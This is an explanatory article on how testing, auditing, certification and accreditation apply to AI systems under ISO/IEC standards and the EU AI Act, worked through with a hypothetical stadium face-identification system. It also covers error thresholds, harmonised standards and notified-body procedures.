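# Certifying AI systems: how testing, auditing and certification fit together in law and practice

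## What testing, auditing, certification and accreditation do

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that something meets stated requirements. It can cover a kettle, a company's way of handling customer data or an AI system. The evidence usually comes from tests of the product, audits of the organisation that makes it, or both. Accreditation is a formal confirmation by an authoritative body that laboratories, auditors or certification bodies are themselves competent and impartial.

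Testing, auditing, certification and accreditation are together called conformity assessment. The vocabulary comes from two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, which first compiled it for manufactured goods and now keep it in ISO/IEC 17000. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, and adds in a note that the result can be negative. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), which sets the EU's rules on accreditation, includes that possibility in the definition itself, as the process of demonstrating *whether* a product, process, service, system, person or body meets the requirements. The EU wording is better because an assessment that could have only one result would give a buyer no information.

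Conformity assessment must start from a requirement, which ISO/IEC defines as a stated need or expectation, whether general or detailed. If the parties merely share a hope that a system will be "safe", a laboratory has nothing to measure. This increasingly matters to software companies because the EU's AI Act will make conformity assessment compulsory for many AI systems.

A hypothetical face identification system for stadiums helps explain the terms. A company develops and sells the system, and the stadium's operator runs it and keeps a list of banned visitors with their photographs. Cameras at the gates photograph each visitor, and the software scores how closely the face matches each photograph on the list. When a score passes a set threshold, a steward gets an alert and decides whether to stop the visitor. The system can flag an innocent visitor or miss a banned one. Raising the threshold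 makes the first error less common but the second more common, so adjusting the threshold alone cannot fix both.

### From requirement to certificate

Suppose the company wants a certificate for this system. ISO/IEC divides the work into six functions: selection, determination, review, decision, attestation and surveillance. In selection, the assessors choose which version of the software, which photographs and which of the company's records to examine. In determination, they gather findings by testing, auditing or both.

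At the review, somebody considers whether that evidence is fit for its purpose. If the laboratory used passport-style photographs in even light, the system may have scored very well, but the reviewer should still send the work back, because visitors arrive at dusk, in hats and scarves, looking at their phones. The decision comes after the review. In ISO/IEC's wording, it is a conclusion about whether somebody has demonstrated that the object fulfils the requirements. A refusal therefore does not necessarily mean that the system is bad, since the company may only have failed to show that it meets the requirements.

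Attestation is the issuing of the statement, in this case the certificate. Every statement has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers, and anybody who relies on a certificate should read the scope first. A certificate for version 3 of the matching software, tested with one type of camera, covers only that version used with that type of camera. ISO/IEC also notes that the assurance a certificate conveys is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. If a wrongly ejected visitor sues the operator, the certificate gives the operator legal protection only if some law or contract provides for it.

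The certification body keeps the statement valid through surveillance, which means repeating some of the assessment at intervals. If the system no longer meets the requirements, the body can suspend the certificate for a time or withdraw it.

### Who does the assessing

The same test can carry very different weight depending on who ran it. ISO/IEC sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the object being assessed. An assessment by the system's provider is first-party, and the resulting statement is a declaration. The assessment is still first-party if the provider hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. An assessment by someone with a user's interest in the system, such as the stadium operator trying it out before buying it, is second-party. ISO/IEC also puts regulators who protect consumers in this group. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider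 and has no user's interest in the object, and by definition only a third party can certify.

By putting the CE marking on a kettle sold in the EU, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's conformity. The mark is easily mistaken for an official approval, but under the 2008 regulation only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix it. For some products an independent body must first have examined the design or the factory, while for others the manufacturer's own control is enough. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, sets out all the EU procedures, which range from the manufacturer's control alone to outside examination of every item.

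The term "self-certification", common in writing about AI, is a contradiction in ISO/IEC's vocabulary. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) uses an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to evaluate an example system that recognises emotions in faces. The exercise gave the evaluation a structure, but the paper states plainly that it is not the conformity assessment the AI Act requires.

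One argument against letting companies assess their own AI systems is that outsiders have little reason to believe the results. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that the public and other outside parties do not see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because each organisation does them in its own way and rarely shares the results. However, internal auditors can look at source code and training data every day and get faults fixed before the product is sold, while an outside assessor sees only what the contract or the law allows.

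An independent assessment is not necessarily a certification either. Verma and colleagues recount how the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and reported racial bias. This outside audit was influential, but COMPAS's maker had not applied for a certificate and ProPublica was not deciding whether to grant one.

### Checking the checkers

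A certificate is only about as reliable as the body that issued it, and accreditation is the usual way to check that body. ISO/IEC defines accreditation as a third-party attestation that a conformity assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in performing specific activities. A body accredited to audit management systems is not thereby accredited to test face recognition, so a buyer has to check which activities the accreditation certificate names. Accreditation is a judgment of the people who assess the stadium system, not of the system itself.

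Outside the EU, the authority to accredit can come from a government, a contract or market acceptance. In the EU, each member state has a single national accreditation body, although a state may use another state's body. An accreditation body must not make a profit, sell consultancy, own shares in the bodies it assesses or offer the same services as they do. The person who carries out an assessment must not be the one who decides on the accreditation. The accreditation body must keep monitoring the certification bodies it has accredited, and must restrict, suspend or withdraw the accreditation of any that lose their competence or seriously breach their obligations. A member state can also choose assessors for EU product rules without accreditation, but it must then give the Commission and the other member states documentary evidence that the assessors are competent.

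CEN and CENELEC describe this structure of checks as five levels. The bottom level is the object being assessed, here the stadium system, and the requirements that apply to it. The levels above contain the requirements for the assessor, from detailed rules for a particular subject to general standards for testing or certifying. The top level contains the requirements for accreditation bodies, and CEN and CENELEC call accreditation the last level of public control. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another under rules that the Commission helps to oversee, and each member state monitors its own. Ending the checks there seems reasonable, but accreditation bodies that share a blind spot about a new technology will probably not notice it in one another.

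On 1 January 2026 a single organisation, now known as Global ACI, took over from the two bodies that had coordinated accreditation worldwide, one for laboratories and one for certification. It has members from 142 countries and one recognition arrangement in place of two, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, an announcement from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body. Such an arrangement is meant to let a buyer in one country trust an accredited certificate from another. The EU's rules may also change. CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act* describes the Commission's plan to revise the framework for product rules, which includes the 2008 regulation, as part of a larger package.

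### What a test, an audit and a certificate can show

A test is a measurement by a set procedure. The laboratory might show the stadium system 10,000 pairs of photographs and report that it missed 2% of the true matches. Deciding whether 2% is good enough is a separate step. According to a Council of the EU document on accreditation, testing determines a product's technical characteristics and does not include examining whether the product conforms to requirements. ISO/IEC is a little less strict and lets a laboratory add its opinion on conformity. The result also applies only to the test conditions, so if nobody was photographed in the rain, the 2% figure does not show how well the system works in rain.

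An audit, as certification bodies mostly practise it, is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, practices and people to see whether it meets the requirements. (ISO/IEC's definition also covers audits of products and services.) Auditors at the stadium company could find out who may change the threshold, whether anybody recorded where the training photographs came from, and what happened to the last ten complaints. They could not learn from this how often the system misses a banned visitor, because a careful company can still make a poor matcher.

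Software still needs audits, because no laboratory can test it completely. CEN and CENELEC report that, under the EU's earlier medical device rules, outside assessment bodies expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system for assessment, even where the law allowed makers to rely on product checks. The reasoning was that testing could not be exhaustive, so the assessor must also look at how the maker develops the software and follows it after sale. The newer rules no longer impose this, but CEN and CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that has chosen to rely on product checks.

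The word "audit" is used loosely in AI. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) compare AI audits with aerospace audits. In aerospace, the auditors are external and independent, the process follows a standard and leaves a record, and the evidence comes from the level at which a fault could occur, so checking for a fault of the whole system requires testing the whole system. Many so-called AI audits lack such conditions, including independence. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that treat the links between an AI system's parts and its surroundings as a core part of the audit. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 propose an approach rather than apply an existing one. The searches date from November 2024, so practice may have changed since.

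A certificate states a conclusion drawn from tests and audits, and adds no new evidence. People most often misread a certificate by mistaking what it covers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, is evidence about how the organisation governs its systems. Assessing how a particular system behaves requires a separate engagement. If the stadium company held this certificate, visitors would learn very little about the cameras from it.

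### Why AI is harder to certify than a kettle

A kettle has few properties that matter for safety, and they are all physical. Its inputs are water and mains current, and an engineer can open it and see why it switches off. Where an EU procedure requires outside examination of a mass-produced product, the assessor often examines one specimen of the type, and the maker then has to show that the production run matches it. The risk is that later items differ from the specimen. With software, every copy can be identical to the one tested, but an update can later change them all at once.

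Nobody wrote down the rule the stadium system uses to decide that two faces match. The company trained the system on examples, and what it learned is stored as numerical weights. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that established methods for certifying software in aircraft and medical devices assume the assessor can access and interpret the software. Weights are hard to interpret in this way. The paper proposes sampling instead. Somebody sets a tolerable failure rate and a range of disturbances to the inputs, and the assessor runs enough trials to conclude, with a bounded chance of statistical error, whether the system meets the specification. This is a sensible substitute, but it provides a weaker kind of knowledge, because the certificate covers only a failure rate and visitors cannot infer from it that the camera will identify them correctly.

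Aviation engineers have met the same difficulty. They trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and back again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) says that for a learned system this link is only statistical, and that some models also choose their outputs partly at random, so the same input can give different answers. These are separate problems. A face matcher with fixed weights will normally give the same two images the same score every time, so a tester can repeat the result but still cannot derive the score from the requirement.

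Open-ended inputs make testing harder. A chess program receives positions that mathematics can describe completely. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) contrasts such systems with those that work on images, sounds or language, where interpreting the inputs and outputs takes human judgement. Nobody can list all the faces, angles and kinds of weather that a system at a stadium gate will encounter. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) concludes that exhaustive testing is infeasible, so military buyers should put more weight on robustness and on the setting in which the system will work.

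Test results also go out of date. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a certificate based only on a snapshot before deployment suits learning-enabled systems poorly, because models are updated, data drift and environments change. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) estimates that evidence that would last for years elsewhere may go out of date in months or even weeks. Weeks seems pessimistic for a face matcher that its maker doesn't update, but much less so for a product built on somebody else's model, because the product's owner may not control the model's updates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this lack of control among the reasons why traditional safety arguments fall short. The owner may also lose access to the model. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology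 company, lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning.

Finally, the harm depends on where people use the system. The same matching software could sort holiday photographs, where a wrong match is a nuisance, or screen people at a stadium gate, where a wrong match means a steward stops an innocent person in front of a crowd. The harm at the gate also depends on the steward's training, the lighting and the quality of the photographs on the list, none of which a test of the model alone covers. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. As a warning from an industry with far stricter practices, they point to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The control software had changed without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in handling its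 errors.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* observes that many AI systems replace people or older machines that were never certified themselves. Before the cameras, the stadium may have had a steward with a folder of photographs. Unless somebody tests the steward too, the company cannot show that its system makes fewer mistakes than the steward.

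## Defining what is certified and against which requirements

Before anyone tests or audits the stadium system, the company and the certification body have to agree on exactly what is to be certified and which requirements it has to meet.

### What a certificate can cover

Under ISO/IEC's definition, the object of an assessment can be a product, an organisation, a person, data, a design or a claim. In AI, it is usually a model, a system in a stated use, a management system, a whole company or a person. A certificate for one does not cover the others, although the certificates can look much the same in an advertisement.

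A model is the part of an AI system that a developer trains. In the stadium system, the model turns two photographs into a score. The system also includes the cameras, the match threshold, the list of banned visitors and the alert to the steward, and choices about these parts can change the results even if the model stays the same. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) set up OpenAI's language model GPT-4o in eight reasonable ways, varying such things as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning. Each set-up sorted the same 1,200 questions from the British Parliament's Prime Minister's Questions into 21 policy topics. Their accuracy, measured against labels from human coders, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but they did not all give the same label on 24.3% of the questions.

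Some of that is noise, since two runs of one unchanged set-up disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average. But the alternative set-ups differed from the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels. Yorke did the repeat runs five months later, under a model name that does not fix the version, so a change in the model may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may well be more consistent. Still, a buyer could not have used a certificate for the model's accuracy to predict how their own set-up would label a particular question.

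A system's certificate is also limited to the use it was issued for, so one for the stadium gates would not cover the same software running on recordings from the car park.

A management system consists of the responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation controls its work. Certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, while certifiers of products follow ISO/IEC 17065, which CEN and CENELEC identify as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems. A certificate for one kind of management system may not count towards another. The European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the standard and the act differ in their concept of risk and in the objectives of their management systems.

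A management certificate may also cover only part of a company. The stadium company could have its face recognition division certified and leave out a division that sells software for screening job applicants. Customers of the second division would learn nothing from the certificate, even if it carries the company's logo.

People can be certified too. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists a new European standard, EN 18274:2026, on the competence of professional AI ethicists. A certificate of competence is evidence of what a person knows and can do. The ethicist's employer can still ignore their advice, and the certificate stays with the ethicist when they change jobs.

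### Turning a vague requirement into a checkable claim

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. No laboratory can test for that, because the company and a wrongly ejected visitor will have different ideas of what is appropriate. A checkable claim has to name the version of the system, its intended purpose, the operating conditions, the metric, the acceptance threshold and the confidence. For the stadium system it could read:

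> Version 3 of the matching software, used with the named camera and match threshold, alerts stewards at stadium gates when a visitor may be on a list of up to 500 banned people. It flags fewer than 0.1% of visitors who are not on the list, at 95% confidence.

| Part of the claim | In the stadium system | What can go wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 3, with a fixed match threshold | An update changes the scores and the company keeps using the old certificate |
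| Intended purpose | Alerting a steward, who decides | The operator connects the alerts to gates that lock automatically |
| Operating conditions | Named camera, outdoor gates, day and night, up to 500 photographs on the list | The company tests indoors with a list of 20 |
| Metric | Share of visitors not on the list whom the system flags | The company reports errors per pair of photographs |
| Acceptance threshold | Below 0.1% | Any result can count as a pass |
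| Confidence | 95% | A lucky result from a small sample counts as a pass |

The choice of metric matters because the software compares each visitor with every photograph on the list, which gives it up to 500 chances per visitor to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly matches 0.1% of pairs. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one wrong match would be 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, and the stewards would stop about two visitors in every five. To flag fewer than 0.1% of visitors, the software has to get fewer than about two pairs in a million wrong, and doubling the list would roughly double the share of visitors flagged. Real comparisons are not independent (a visitor who resembles one banned man may also resemble that man's brother), but the calculation shows why the claim should state the length of the list.

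Wrongly flagging even 0.1% of visitors affects many people in a large crowd. Suppose 40,000 visitors attend a match, ten of them are banned, and the system flags nine of the ten. At the highest error rate the claim allows, it would also flag about 40 visitors who are not banned, so roughly four in five alerts would be wrong. The steward needs to know this, because they will probably treat flagged visitors differently if they expect most alerts to be wrong.

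A system can meet the claim that it flags fewer than 0.1% of innocent visitors by flagging no one. The company therefore also needs to claim that the system catches a minimum share of banned visitors, say 90%, and the system has to meet both claims at the same match threshold.

The 95% means that a system whose true rate was 0.1% or higher would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the system is right about 95% of visitors, or that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. Testing a claim this strict takes thousands of visitors.

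The company should also record whom it left out of the test. When Yorke kept only the 908 of 1,199 questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed. The company could get a similar improvement by discarding photographs in which a scarf covers half the face.

A match threshold means little without the configuration it belongs to. Yorke applied the same rule to all eight set-ups, under which any output scoring below 0.99 would go to a human reviewer. Reviewers would have received 0.9% of the outputs from one set-up and 41.0% from another, although in some set-ups the score may have come from a point before the final answer. Yorke suggests a short record that lists the intended use, the version and configuration, the people or cases in the test, the exclusions, the rule for human review, the person responsible and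 what nobody has tested. Yorke did not test how well such a record works, but a certification body would need nearly all of this information.

### Who chooses the threshold

The 0.1% is invented, and a real company would need a source for its figure. Yorke also compared 37 documents on the assurance of AI in public services, 19 from UK public bodies and 18 from EU institutions, all current in October 2026. The UK and EU bodies both expect organisations to test AI before use, monitor it and test it again after changes, but largely let them choose the metric and the acceptance threshold. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand to suit the system's purpose, but it doesn't set the numbers. In its AI Playbook, the UK government asks public bodies to find objective measures but doesn't prescribe any.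 Its AI testing framework gives an illustrative threshold, under which reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. At the stadium, a system that was wrong about one visitor in five would flag 8,000 innocent people in a crowd of 40,000.

A guide from audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, and the AI Act requires consistent performance, but neither sets a limit on how much the results may vary between runs.

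The two groups differ more in whom they make responsible. The UK documents mostly call for public bodies to check their own use of AI, while the EU makes providers responsible for much of the testing. Under the AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. In the UK's transparency template, a public body may leave the model's specification blank for some off-the-shelf models. A British council buying such a model may therefore have to ask the seller for accuracy figures that an EU buyer should find in the instructions once the high-risk rules apply.

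Yorke coded the documents with AI assistance and checked every entry against the source. The comparison covers what the documents require, not what organisations do, and a different selection of documents could have produced somewhat different results.

There is a good argument for leaving the threshold open, since no single error rate could suit both a face matcher and a program that sorts letters, and the people who know the task are best placed to judge how serious its errors are. However, the company that chooses the threshold also profits from passing the test. If it measured an error rate of 0.3%, it could declare that anything under 0.5% is appropriate. It therefore matters that the company sets the threshold before the test, and the certification body should ask for the reasons behind the threshold as well as the test result.

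### How a standard gets its legal effect

European standards could narrow this discretion. Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set out essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these standards from one or more of three private organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. For AI, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint the experts who write its drafts, and outsiders can comment during a public enquiry. According to the Commission, seven of its officials are registered as observers. They explain the law to the experts but do not draft or vote.

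The Commission then checks whether the finished standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices, whether others can reproduce its tests, and whether its requirements concern the product rather than the competence or resources of the company that makes it. The last criterion fits the AI Act awkwardly, since the act itself has requirements for how a provider organises its work. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fit together.

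If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. A provider that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, so authorities must take it to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. A provider may use another method, but must then argue that this method is good enough. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, so a standard on keeping logs would not help the stadium company defend its accuracy figures. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a listed standard, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the listing.

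If no adequate standard arrives, the Commission can write its own technical requirements, which the AI Act calls common specifications. Following them gives the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Its reluctance is understandable, because it would have to find elsewhere much of the engineering knowledge that the committee now supplies.

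In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the law would set clearer deadlines, clarify that common specifications are a targeted fallback, and let companies rely on interim documents while the committees finish the full standards. The Commission estimates that these changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, which is still a long time in AI.

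### Missed deadlines and the first listed standard

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The Commission updated the request in June 2025, but official sources give different dates for the new deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives August 2025, while a presentation from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. Most of the standards missed both dates.

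In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. One was to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). By the end of July 2026 they had published EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems for AI providers, which *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first standard in support of the AI Act. The Commission listed it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

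A week later, when the European Parliament updated its briefing, the other standards were still under development. The drafts on Portail Qualité's list cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and the accuracy of computer vision. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), did not go out to the national standards bodies for comment until May 2026.

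Following EN 18286 would give the stadium company a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not for how often its cameras flag the wrong person. The company should watch the draft standard on computer vision, prEN 18281. Its title refers to evaluation methods, so it will probably help the company measure its error rate, but the company may still have to choose and defend the 0.1% figure itself.

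The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It refers their developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not give a presumption of conformity.

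### Private bodies and fundamental rights

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that private organisations were writing rules that have legal force and affect fundamental rights, and that the public could not see who was writing them. The committee's minutes and list of participants are not public, and the group believes a few large companies dominate the work. It wants the minutes and the experts' affiliations published, and consultants to name the clients they represent.

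The legal argument for disclosure rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated listed harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The European Commission replies that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission lists it, so neither drafts nor minutes are law. It also argues that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, that the court has not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. The Commission's position is therefore defensible, but by the time a standard has legal force, outsiders may be unable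 to find out who argued for which requirement.

The case for technical committees is fairly strong. Writing a test that two laboratories can repeat with the same result takes engineers who have built and tested AI systems, and many of them work in industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards. The committee also includes organisations that represent small firms, workers and consumers. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU helps fund all three organisations, and ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for all its standards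 work. But the Commission concedes that they still struggle with the cost of taking part, the length of the process and a shortage of people with the right skills.

It is hard to tell whether industry dominates. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts, but it holds no official statistics. The membership list does not show who employs each expert, and the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. Even a reliable headcount would not show who had the time to write the text. Publishing the affiliations would settle at least part of the argument and would probably do little harm to the quality of the standards.

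Engineers can settle some of the committee's choices, such as how to photograph visitors and count errors, but how many innocent people a steward may stop is a question about rights. If a standard set that number, a private committee would have decided it, and if the standard left it open, the company would decide. The Commission can refuse to list a standard that fails to meet the law's requirements, but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of one that meets them.

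The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them and that it is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness, and made the request public on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The standardisation law that the Commission proposed in October would go some way towards this by placing transparency requirements on standards bodies, strengthening their duty to involve civil society, academics and public authorities, and giving everybody free access to standards developed under EU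 law. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree to it.

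## Finding the procedure that EU law requires

Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk AI systems may assess their own systems, but some must use a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. To find out which procedure applies, a provider has to determine whether its system is high-risk, whether an exception removes it from that class, and what Article 43 then requires.

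The Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed which procedure the AI Act requires in some cases, so older guides to the act are wrong in places, especially about AI in machinery and other regulated products.

### Two ways of being high-risk

Article 6(1) deals with products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, boats and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product's own law requires a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale.

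The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component". Under the amended text, set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that stops a lift's doors from closing on somebody therefore counts, but software that sends an idle lift to the floor where people usually wait doesn't, because it only saves them time. The amendments also leave out products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as a wireless camera that might interfere with other radio signals.

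Under Article 6(2), an AI system is high-risk if it is for a use listed in Annex III of the act, unless an exception applies. The listed uses fall into eight areas, which include biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. In many of these uses, a mistake affects somebody's rights rather than their safety. For example, a product safety law would not cover a program that wrongly rejects a job applicant, because the mistake injures nobody.

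The high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, a company that lawfully sells even one unit before that date can go on selling the same type and model without certification. The stadium company could therefore avoid an assessment by selling version 3 in November 2027 and never changing its design significantly, although few software companies could go long without such a change. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

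### The exceptions

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption covers four situations: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make. A program that sorts job applications by date would probably qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not, partly because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics.

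The provider decides whether its system qualifies for an exception. It has to write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the reasons, but nobody has to approve them in advance, so a provider that wants to avoid the cost of an assessment has a motive to interpret the exceptions broadly.

The European Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, after missing its 2 February deadline for issuing guidelines. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission wants the exceptions read narrowly because they remove systems from rules that protect fundamental rights. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reports that the Commission would also treat components as one system if together they materially influence a decision. A provider could not escape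 the rules by selling the part that scores applicants separately from the part that ranks them.

### Which procedure follows

*Article 43*, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, assigns a procedure to each group of high-risk systems.

| System | Procedure | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | The provider or a notified body |
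| Biometrics in all other cases | Annex VII | A notified body |
| The other seven areas in Annex III | Annex VI | The provider |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | The product law's own procedure, with parts of Annex VII | Depends on the product law |

Section B of Annex I lists product laws that cover vehicles, aircraft and now machinery. Article 43 does not apply to these products. Instead, the EU will write the AI requirements into the laws for each type of product.

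*Annex VI*, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes internal control, in which the provider carries out three checks itself and no outsider has to review them before the system goes on sale. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would first verify that its quality management system meets the act's requirements. It would then examine its technical documentation to see whether the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data and accuracy. Finally, it would verify that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation.

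### What a notified body does

The procedure in *Annex VII*, on the European Commission's website, involves two applications. In the first, the company asks a notified body to assess its quality management system. This application must list every AI system the company develops under that quality system and include the technical documentation for each. The company must also declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which stops it from applying to several and keeping the most lenient decision. The notified body then decides whether the quality system is good enough and gives its reasons.

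The other application concerns the AI system itself. The notified body first examines the technical documentation. If it needs the training, validation and testing data for its task, the company must give it full access, remotely where appropriate. The notified body can also demand further evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the company's own tests do not satisfy it.

The notified body can get access to the trained model and its weights only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking, and it must give reasons for its request. Trade secrets law still applies.

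This order makes sense for a face matcher. An assessor can measure how often the software flags the wrong person by running it on photographs, and reading the weights would probably add little. The data are more revealing, because an assessor with both the training and test photographs can find any overlap between them, which would make the company's measured error rate too low. The restriction on the weights is a bigger handicap when a fault shows up only in rare situations, since an assessor who has to try everything else first may run out of time or money.

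If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states the body's conclusions and any conditions. Otherwise, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. If the problem is the training data, the company has to retrain the system before it applies again. Retraining a large model could cost far more than the assessment.

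After issuing the certificate, the notified body audits the quality system periodically and may test the certified systems again during those audits. It can also visit the premises where the company designs and tests its systems. The company must tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance, and some of these changes require a new assessment.

### The stadium system's route

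Before the company looks for a procedure, it should check whether the use is legal. The AI Act bans the police from identifying people in real time in publicly accessible places, unless they do so for one of a few listed purposes and have authorisation from a court or an independent authority. A stadium counts as publicly accessible even though visitors need a ticket. The ban does not cover an operator that enforces its own list of banned visitors, but it could apply if the police asked the operator to look for suspects. EU data protection law also applies, and the operator may need permission under that law even if the system has a certificate under the AI Act.

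The matching software is not a safety component of any product in Annex I, so Article 6(1) does not apply. Annex III applies because it lists remote biometric identification. The act defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. Visitors who look at their phones as they walk through a gate are not actively involved. A gate that only compared each season-ticket holder with the photograph on their own ticket would fall outside the list, because a one-to-one comparison is verification.

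The company might claim an exception by arguing that the software only prepares a decision and the steward makes it. This would probably fail, because the steward stops a visitor in response to the alert, so the software materially influences the outcome.

The system is therefore high-risk and belongs to the biometrics group, the only part of Annex III for which the act can require a notified body. The company could choose internal control if it had applied harmonised standards to all the requirements for the system itself, including those on risk management, data and accuracy. EN 18286 does not meet this condition, because it covers only the company's quality management. If the other standards are not available when the company needs its assessment, and the Commission has not written common specifications, the company has to use Annex VII. If the Commission lists a standard with a restriction,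 the company needs a notified body only for the restricted part.

If a system goes to an outside assessor (a notified body) because there is no standard, the assessor must also decide without one whether flagging 0.1% of innocent visitors is an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Another notified body might decide differently, and the company can choose between them.

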